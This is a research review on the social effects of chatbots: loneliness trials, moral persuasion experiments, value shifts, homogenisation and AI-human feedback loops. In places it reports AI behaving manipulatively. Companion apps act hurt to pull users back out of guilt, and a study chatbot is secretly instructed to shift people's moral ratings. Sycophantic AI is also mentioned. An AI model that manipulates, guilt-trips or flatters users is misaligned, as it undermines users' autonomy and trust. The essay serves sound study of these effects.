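De Freitas also suggests why someone might return to an AI they no longer enjoy. Companion apps often act hurt when the user leaves, which may make the user feel the same urge to care for them that people feel towards a child or a pet. If so, some users may return out of guilt. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness but not guilt, so their results can't be used to test this explanation.

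### A chatbot or a stranger

No group in the month-long steering trials talked to a person instead of an AI, but a smaller trial included one. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a fellow student they didn't know, another texted a chatbot named "Sam" that was designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the third wrote one sentence in a journal.

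Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Students in both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, so the number of messages does not explain the difference.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that human partners eased loneliness more than Sam did, even though Sam expressed more empathy. Students were more likely to return a person's empathy than Sam's. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how much support students could give, so other differences between Sam and a student could also explain the result. For example, a fellow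 student might become a real friend or introduce someone to other people. De Freitas adds that the students in the human pairs first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

The students also knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the partner's words from the effect of the label. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people felt closer to a partner labelled as human, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. The label could account for part of the students' benefit. Testing this would mean telling some students for two weeks that their AI partner was human, a much longer deception than most experiments involve.

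### Why results on loneliness conflict

Some studies find that chatbots relieve loneliness, some find no effect, and others link them to more loneliness. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things.

The most favourable results concern short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube videos. In its week-long experiment, people who talked to a chatbot every day were less lonely than those who did not. To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?* puts the benefit at 14 points out of 100, but UX Tigers attributes only 7 points to the chatbot, because loneliness also fell by 10 points in the group without one. De Freitas, who led the research, notes that the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

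If each conversation gives relief that soon wears off, a study that asks about loneliness straight afterwards will find a benefit, but one that asks about people's lives in general may not. Li's students fit this pattern, since they were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam but no less lonely after two weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) similarly found that repeatedly discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI made people feel good at the time but did not increase their connection to people in their lives.

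Many trials are also too small to detect modest effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The study found no difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. But only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

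The Replika users reported wanting company and support more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. Those who saw the chatbot as more human-like said it had helped their relationships more. Their social health scores did not show this benefit, so they may have overestimated the chatbot's effect.

Findings that chatbots make people lonelier often come from comparing heavy users with light ones. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time using the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after allowing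 for their starting scores.

However, participants chose how long to talk. Someone going through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and so used the chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that the season or holidays had caused both changes.

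The randomly assigned topics provide better evidence. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting. This roughly matches the slightly worse emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found after emotional conversations. But the results for dependence differ. Personal topics made people less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than freely chosen topics did, whereas in the steering trial emotional topics made people rely on the AI more than policy debates did. This may be because the studies used different comparison topics or asked different questions about dependence.

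Longer studies also have difficulty separating cause from effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey of 2,000 adults in four countries, which linked even small increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and then turned to chatbots.

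### Taking the AI away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. In a trial that ran from May to July 2026, they paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on other devices.

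The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though fewer people answered that survey. The general mood of those who gave up AI did not improve significantly.

Companionship can't explain much of this, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that participants had been using ChatGPT instead of asking other people for small kinds of help, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. Some participants described asking people for such help again, but only 8% of participants' comments on their social lives mentioned this, and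 42% reported little or no change.

Participants in the experiment knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or a day, which could have influenced their answers. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though a reanalysis that accounted for the difference gave similar results. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may have chosen not to take part.

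Still, the result is compatible with the trials that found no effect. Those trials added a few minutes of conversation a day, which probably displaced little contact with other people. Zhao and colleagues removed an assistant that people already used routinely, and those who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from losing it. Also, neither Guingrich and Graziano nor Li could have reliably detected an effect as small as 0.10 standard deviations.

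The effect may also depend on the user. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that it varies with age, attachment style and patterns of use. University students are surrounded by possible friends, so an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with one of them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the texting trial, told UBC News that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Even relief that fades by morning could be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

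## Can a chatbot change a person's moral values?

The month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI measured what people liked, wanted and believed, but not what they considered right or wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied moral judgement directly. Its data support the claim that five minutes with a chatbot can change how wrong someone thinks a particular act is, which is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

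### Eight misdeeds and five-minute conversations

Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong read about eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and said how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then gave both ratings again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all the acts once more.

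For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the person's rating. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to undo the damage. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot brought up foreseeable harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, a chatbot running on the same model talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The experiment therefore compared discussing an act with an AI to not discussing it with anyone.

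| Conversation | People | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot encouraged a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in whichever direction the chatbot pushed, but the averages stayed on the same side of the midpoint. People who had thought an act was seriously wrong generally still thought so afterward.

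The effect on punishment was weaker and less consistent. A measure that combined both directions showed a small effect straight after the conversations but none two weeks later. When Teng and colleagues analysed the directions separately, the only significant change was that people whom the chatbot had encouraged to be stricter wanted more punishment after two weeks (4.25, compared with 3.23 at first). They did not want significantly more straight after the conversation.

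Teng and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the persuasion. They conclude that participants had not, because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But a person can notice that a chatbot is steering the conversation and still like it, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a chat about pets.

### Persuasion or drift towards the middle

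The chatbot almost always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings also tend to move that way without a chatbot, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who rates an act 8 may have been in a harsh mood, and her next rating will probably be closer to her usual view.

The stable average in the control condition doesn't rule out the possibility that ratings could drift toward the middle without any persuasion. If a person's ratings of two control acts move from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3, the average stays at 5 and doesn't show either change. If the same changes follow conversations in which the chatbot argued against each initial rating, both count as successes for the chatbot.

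Moral judgements vary a good deal even without persuasion. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) presented 288 people, mostly British, with six situations and asked in each whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five. They asked again about a week later. People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

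That figure gives a rough idea of how much drift to expect:

expected later rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

The average first rating in Teng and colleagues' study was about 6. With a correlation of 0.66, acts first rated 7.48 would drift to 6 + 0.66 × 1.48 = 6.98 without any persuasion. That is a fall of 0.50, compared with an actual fall of 0.67 after two weeks. Acts first rated 3.19 would drift up by about 0.95, compared with an actual rise of 1.48. On these numbers, drift could account for more than half of the two-week change, but they are only illustrative because the correlation comes from different dilemmas and a different scale.

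Teng and colleagues checked for drift in a supplementary analysis by splitting the control acts into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed significantly for the discussed acts, but not for control acts with similar first ratings. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was not drift, although the result for leniency was borderline (p = 0.045).

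To measure the effect after two weeks, the researchers compared the second rating with the third. Ratings of control acts rated above 5 fell significantly, while ratings of the acts that people had discussed with the lenient chatbot stayed about the same. The researchers read this as lasting persuasion, but it means that the gap between the two sets of ratings was narrowing. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the third in both conditions, but they don't report one, so it is unknown how much of the persuasion lasted.

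Even the immediate result might be partly due to reflection rather than persuasion. Only the persuasive conversations made people think about the act for five minutes, and thinking longer about anything may make a judgement less extreme. The researchers could have separated the two effects by choosing at random which way the chatbot pushed each person, so that it sometimes encouraged someone who had judged the act harshly to judge it more harshly.

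### Effect sizes that do not match the tests

The paper's abstract says the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but this seems to come from a reporting error. When the same people provide both measurements, the standardised effect size is the test statistic t divided by the square root of the number of people. For the combined measure straight after the conversations, t was 3.514 with 51 people, so the effect size should be 3.514 / √51 = 0.49, but the paper gives 0.181. Two weeks later, t was 2.081 with 45 people, so it should be 0.31, but the paper gives 0.413. With the recalculated values, the effect shrinks over the two weeks instead of doubling.

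The paper also reports effect sizes for each direction that are much too large. For the stricter view, it gives 1.58 immediately after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later. These numbers appear to be the standard deviations of people's changes, because dividing the average changes by them reproduces the paper's significance levels. The same division gives the correct effect sizes, 0.79 and 0.65. For the more lenient view, the correct effect sizes are 0.61 and 0.64. These are still medium to large effects, but they measure change from the first rating and so include any drift. The ratings did not differ significantly between the second and third occasions.

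### A stronger test with two moral theories

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the problem of drift by randomly assigning the direction of persuasion. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone, discussed each one with their assigned chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

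Someone who refuses to harm one person to save several may care a lot about the rule against harm or little about the outcome. To separate the two, the researchers used ten dilemmas in which harm does more good than it costs and ten in which it does not. For example, one dilemma might involve torturing a man to stop a bomb, and another torturing him to stop a prank. The standard calculation is

outcome score = share of harm rejected when it does little good − share rejected when it does much good

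rule score = share of harm rejected when it does much good / (1 − outcome score)

A person might reject harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where it does little good and in six of the ten where it does much good. Their outcome score would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and their rule score would be 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.86.

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Both groups had similar scores at the start, so drift cannot explain these gaps. Two weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The effect also faded in the corrected figures for Teng and colleagues' combined measure.

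The first experiment compared two versions of an AI, but the second, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who used the rule-based chatbot had higher rule scores (d = 0.77), and people who used the outcome-based chatbot had higher outcome scores (d = 0.67). Neither experiment included a human partner, so a person making the same arguments might have changed the scores as much.

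Participants in the second experiment also answered questions about eleven policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each policy by raising their rule scores. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. If this result holds up, it would mean that a conversation about one moral question can change someone's answers to others.

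But the evidence is indirect. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much of the chatbot's influence passed through the rule score, and their estimate depends partly on a correlation between rule scores and policy views. People who care more about rules may differ in other ways that affect their politics. The pattern is also strange for a change in moral principles, because the same shift would reduce support for both gun restrictions and torture. The researchers suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules avoid endorsing any new policy.

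### Asking an AI for moral advice

These chatbots had instructions to apply a theory or push people in a particular direction, but most people who ask for moral advice use an ordinary chatbot. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, studied such advice two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed one of its answers to Americans who had to judge a dilemma in which a runaway trolley would kill five people. In one version, the only way to stop the trolley was to push a stranger off a bridge.

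The advice moved people's judgements in both directions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect when the researchers attributed it to a human-sounding "moral advisor", so knowing that it came from a chatbot did little to reduce its influence. 80% of people said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements people said they would have made also depended on which advice they had read, so many must have underestimated its influence. The study analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly identified both the advice and its source. These people had probably read the advice more carefully than most, so the measured effect may be too large.

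Newer models are more consistent in some respects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that superficial changes in wording had relatively little effect on four models' verdicts. However, the verdicts often changed when the story's point of view changed, and even more often when the format of the question did, for instance when the model had to give its verdict before its explanation. A user who describes her own quarrel chooses both the point of view and the format. A model's advice can also change between versions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that a later version of ChatGPT gave more utilitarian advice on two famous dilemmas than an earlier one.

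Good arguments do not seem to make people more likely to accept moral advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found that an AI's recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. For conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, the evidence mattered a great deal. Perhaps people asking about an everyday dilemma mostly want a second opinion, and look at the reasons only to check that the advice isn't ridiculous. Some users also deferred this way in real conversations, repeatedly accepting Claude's verdicts on their partners.

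### When a changed verdict is a changed value

Suppose a woman rates the teacher with the ruler 8 out of 9, then lowers her rating to 7 after the chatbot asks whether the teacher was under pressure and whether the student came to any lasting harm. She may care about children's safety as much as before but have a different picture of what happened, which would be a change in belief. Or she may have decided that teachers deserve more understanding in general, which would be closer to a change in values. Teng and colleagues asked only about the same eight acts, so their results fit either explanation. Lyu and colleagues' scores are more general because they cover twenty dilemmas, but people had discussed every dilemma with the chatbot and may have remembered its arguments.

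Psychologists who study values usually ask about people's goals rather than their judgments of right and wrong. The most widely used theory, by Shalom Schwartz, treats values as broad goals that guide people across many situations. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes the latest version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which contains 57 short portraits of people with different goals. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6.

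The theory concerns priorities, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their score for each value. Someone who rates ambition 4 but averages 3 across all the portraits therefore gives it a higher priority than someone who rates it 5 and averages 5.

Rahman and colleagues used this method to test whether an ordinary conversation with an AI changes people's priorities. Two hundred Americans wrote advice for strangers facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would rather stay. After each dilemma, they answered a different third of the questionnaire. Before writing about the second dilemma, most of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions did not mention any values. The control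 group instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal goals relative to social goals than the control group did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the change came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while concern for others hardly fell. The difference had disappeared minutes later, when everyone handled the third dilemma without AI.

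A shift that disappears so quickly is probably not a change in lasting values. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's long-term ranking of values from the values that are active during a particular decision, and they think the conversation affected only the active values. Even a temporary shift could matter, because people often consult an AI while making a decision.

It is less clear whether the shift depended on talking to an AI. Rahman and colleagues point out that all three models tend to express Western, individualistic values, which might explain why they all moved people in the same direction. But people in the conversation groups also spent almost four minutes longer on the task. Talking through a dilemma about a job offer with any partner might make people think more about success, and no group talked to a person for comparison.

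### Does AI influence last longer than human influence?

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may last longer than people's, because the effect they found lasted two weeks, whereas social conformity fades within about three days. Their study had no human persuaders. The three-day figure comes from *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), in which Huang, Kendrick and Yu asked people to rate how attractive faces were and then showed them a peer group's ratings. Participants rated the faces again after one, three or seven days, or after three months, and the group's influence lasted no more than three days, as Bownds (2014) reports in *An opinion due to social conformity lasts only a few days*.

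In one study, people saw a number beside a stranger's face, while in the other they discussed a moral question for five minutes. The number came with no reasons that a person could remember two weeks later. The studies differ in subject, length and method, as well as in whether the influence came from people or an AI, and any of these differences could explain why one effect lasted longer than the other.

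Influence without AI can also last longer than a few days. In a 2014 experiment cited by Rahman and colleagues, a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect on their values four weeks later. When researchers compared AI with human persuaders on political questions, most of the AI's lead over humans had disappeared some months later. A fair comparison for moral judgements would give some participants a human partner with the same instructions and time as the chatbot.

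### Values that are still forming

Adults' values usually change slowly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* cites three likely causes of change after childhood from Schwartz: upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical decline with age, and life events such as marriage or retirement. A few conversations with a chatbot are unlikely to have a similar effect.

Children and adolescents may be easier to influence than adults. According to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, children first copy the priorities of people who matter to them, then settle on ones of their own during adolescence, when they are forming an identity. In a survey reported in Movieguide's *Is Your Child Getting Advice About Their Body from AI?*, just over 80% of children aged 9 to 12 said they used or interacted with AI.

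*Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies that followed 7,126 children and adolescents in six countries over time. To measure values, researchers showed children as young as five short animations of characters pursuing different goals and asked which characters were most and least like them. Teenagers answered versions of the adult questionnaire. Children whose values fitted together poorly, for example because they gave equal importance to independence and obedience, tended to change their values more later. If a chatbot can influence young people's values, these children might be the most open to it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

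The closest experimental evidence on children concerns conformity to other people. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* found that six-year-olds adjusted their ratings of faces to match a group's and still did so a day later, while younger children did not. This shows that six-year-olds can absorb other people's opinions, but ratings of faces are not values, and an AI might influence children more or less than a group of peers does.

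Whether AI affects how values form is therefore an open question, and short experiments with adults cannot answer it. A suitable study would measure young people's values before they start using an AI regularly and several times over the following years. It would need questions unrelated to anything they had discussed with the AI, and some record of their behaviour, such as how they treat classmates or spend their time. Deliberately steering children's values would be unethical, but researchers could randomly choose which schools get an ordinary AI tutor first and give students at some of the other schools extra time with a human tutor.

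## Effects on groups and whole populations

Eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot shifted the vote in an imaginary referendum by about 1 percentage point. Multiplying such a result by the number of AI users would not show the effect on a whole country. Individual shifts may cancel out or fade before the next ones arrive, and friends and newspapers may correct them. The shifts may also spread to people who never use AI.

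In a hypothetical population, half the people rate a policy 40 out of 100 and half rate it 60, and AI then moves everyone's rating by one point.

| What AI does | Ratings of the two halves | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 and 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Moves everyone towards the policy | 41 and 61 | 51 | 20 |
| Moves each half further towards its own side | 39 and 61 | 50 | 22 |
| Moves each half towards the other | 41 and 59 | 50 | 18 |

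A slanted chatbot that everyone used might produce the change in the second row, and one that strengthened whatever its users already thought might produce the change in the third. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants changed as in the fourth row after talking to ordinary, mildly flattering chatbots. The average alone would not show the changes in the third and fourth rows.

The total effect of repeated shifts is smaller than their sum because earlier shifts partly fade. If AI added one point every month and 40% of the accumulated shift lasted into the next month, roughly as in the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the total would approach 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points. Without fading, it would reach 12 points after a year.

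### How groups amplify and correct early choices

People also respond to one another, which can enlarge a small initial difference. In the classic demonstration, a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs online. One group could not see what others had downloaded, while eight separate groups each saw their own download counts. In those eight groups, early downloads attracted more downloads, so success was more unequal and different songs became hits in different groups. A later reanalysis found that popularity gradually moved back towards the songs people had preferred when choosing independently.

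Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices departed from independent judgement about nine times as far as people's had, or about four times as far when the songs were also sorted by popularity. The AI groups were also worse at correcting themselves. More capable models followed the crowd less, however, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison is rough, because the agents read lyrics while people listened to music. The study also didn't test groups that mixed people and AI agents, which may behave differently from groups of either kind.

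### Stories in mixed networks

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) compared a network of people, a network of GPT-4o copies and a mixed network on a storytelling task. Each network had 25 positions in a five-by-five grid, and every position started with the same short story. In each of 25 rounds, a participant at each position chose a story from the neighbouring positions and elaborated on it for the next round. The study included 879 people, each of whom contributed once.

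The AI-only stories were the most varied at first but became more alike. Stories from the mixed network of people and AI started about as varied as those from the human-only network, but ended up the most varied of the three. The researchers attribute this to a division of labour in which people kept John, the cat and the key in their stories, while the AI dropped them and wrote about dreams and the cosmos.

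However, the researchers measured diversity by how few words the stories shared. A collection that is half domestic and half cosmic will score well on that measure even if the stories within each half are much alike. *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger version of the experiment with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, partly addresses this objection. It found that people's own contributions were more varied in mixed networks than in human-only ones. Combining GPT and Claude in one network also gave some of the benefit, which suggests that different kinds of contributors matter, whether or not some are human.

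In the 2025 experiment, the mixed network's stories were more diverse but not more creative, according to human raters. They averaged 2.33 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.48 for the human network's stories and 3.57 for the AI network's. The mixed network's ratings improved over the rounds, while the human network's did not.

The ranking for diversity was different in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), where participants tried to guess a hidden word. The proportion of different words guessed was 0.86 among people working alone, 0.58 in mixed groups and 0.37 among AI agents. Yet the mixed groups performed best. Variety is less useful once a group is closing in on a correct answer, so losing diversity does not always harm the group.

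### Opinions in mixed networks

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of grid to study disagreement over whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The grid began with a few more statements on one side than the other, for example 14 for and 11 against. Over eight rounds, participants saw their neighbours' statements, picked the one they thought the group was most likely to accept, and rewrote it. The AI participants ran on xAI's Grok-4-Fast. The researchers did not tell the human participants which statements came from AI.

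Another model scored each statement as 1 (for), 0 (neutral or balanced) or −1 (against). The researchers then calculated

polarisation = average of (score − average score)²

This is 0 if everyone has the same score. A split of 14 to 11 gives 0.99.

| Network | Final polarisation | Times the researchers ran it |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 1 |
| AI only | 0.36 on average | 21 |
| Half people, half AI | 0.20 | 1 |

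The mixed network ended with the least disagreement, but this is weak evidence that mixing people and AI reduces polarisation. The published statistics imply that results varied between AI-only runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the other networks varied as much, chance could easily explain a gap of 0.25 between two single runs.

The instructions also encouraged agreement by telling participants to represent the group's view instead of their own. When Gaubert and colleagues told AI agents to give their own opinions, polarisation ended at 0.57 instead of 0.36. In the mixed network, disagreement fell partly because the statements against the claim disappeared, which is not clearly an improvement in the way that finding common ground would be.

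### Are people converging outside the laboratory?

Convergence caused by many people using similar AI is often called homogenisation. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every unassisted idea was unique, while 94% of the ideas developed with ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people independently named their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Youngblood and colleagues distinguish the novelty of one idea from the diversity of a collection. AI can increase novelty while reducing diversity, because many people are drawing on the same source.

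*AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a small but statistically significant homogenising effect. The effect is avoidable in at least some settings. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect*, people received story plots that an AI had written in the style of ten different characters. The stories these people wrote were as varied as those of people who wrote without AI.

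Outside experiments, the evidence is strongest for written style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). When language models rewrote people's texts, they kept the core content but reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50%. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), the study also found that the variability of published writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that higher use of language models was then associated with further decline.

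Words that AI overuses have spiked in writing, but this could happen without any change in the writers, since some of the text came from AI. Speech is a better test of whether people's own language has changed. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts. Words that AI overuses became moderately more common after ChatGPT's release but did not spike as they did in writing. Some were already becoming more popular, and the study could not show how people would have spoken if ChatGPT had never existed.

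Similar wording also need not mean similar ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared 61,565 programs that people had submitted to 285 data-science competitions on the website Kaggle. Many such programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from a comic novel. By May 2026, 92% of programs with a seed used it. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and rose by about 1.2 a month afterwards. (The article's text gives 0.92 for the later rate, but in its regression that is the amount by which the rate increased.)

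The code became more alike in details such as variable names, but Burtch found no such trend in the methods people used to solve the problems. This is probably because people told the AI which method to use and left the details to it. If so, homogenisation affects the choices people do not care to make themselves.

AI may make people's work more similar in other activities than it did on Kaggle, which rewards people for beating one another and so for trying something different. Even on Kaggle, competitions with more AI-written code had slightly more similar methods on one of Burtch's two measures. Someone who asks a chatbot what to think about a new policy may be letting the AI supply the main idea as well as the details.

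Long records can also show that convergence began before AI. Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of four centuries of the board game Go, which found that the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s. Programs that could beat the best human players arrived in 2016 and caused only a modest, short-lived disruption.

There is much less evidence that AI is causing political or moral opinions to converge. The most ambitious search for such evidence has been in research on a possible feedback loop between AI and its users.

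### The lock-in hypothesis

People picked up a bias from Glickman and Sharot's network. If developers then trained the next model on those people's answers, that model could learn the bias and pass it on again. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that such a loop could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In the model, one AI and N − 1 people all estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making independent but imprecise measurements. In each round, the AI combines its own evidence with people's current estimates, and each person combines their own evidence with the AI's estimate. People do not talk to each other. They mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, even though its estimate is partly based on their own earlier estimates.

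Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's evidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as oneself. Each time evidence travels from people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Suppose 100 people use the AI, with λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.05. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.5, so a piece of evidence comes back at half its weight, then a quarter, then an eighth. People overcount it, but only up to about twice its true weight, and new measurements still lead them to the truth. If λ₂ is 0.2 instead, the product is 2, and the same evidence comes back at twice its weight, then four times, then eight. New measurements add only a steady amount, so errors in the earliest evidence soon outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the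 group reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less and, with probability 1, fails to if it is greater than 1.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because a group can fail to reach the exact truth and still come very close. If a hundred people start with good measurements, the estimate they get stuck on could be quite accurate.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much weight the AI gives each user as the number of users grows. With a million users, weights of just over 0.001 each would be enough for lock-in, because the model lets users' combined influence on the AI grow without limit. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual usually falls as a group grows. If the AI gave each person a weight of 1 / (N − 1), the expression would reduce to λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Real AI models also have sources of knowledge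 besides their users' opinions, and people check facts. Qiu and colleagues leave open how far these would counteract the loop.

They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" about contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The authority was another copy of the model that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. This result may not apply to people, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and Hashemi and colleagues' results suggest that less capable models follow a crowd much more readily than people do.

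### Signs of lock-in in chat data

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They analysed about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart the concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

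The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. All six of their measures again suggested lower diversity after the switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

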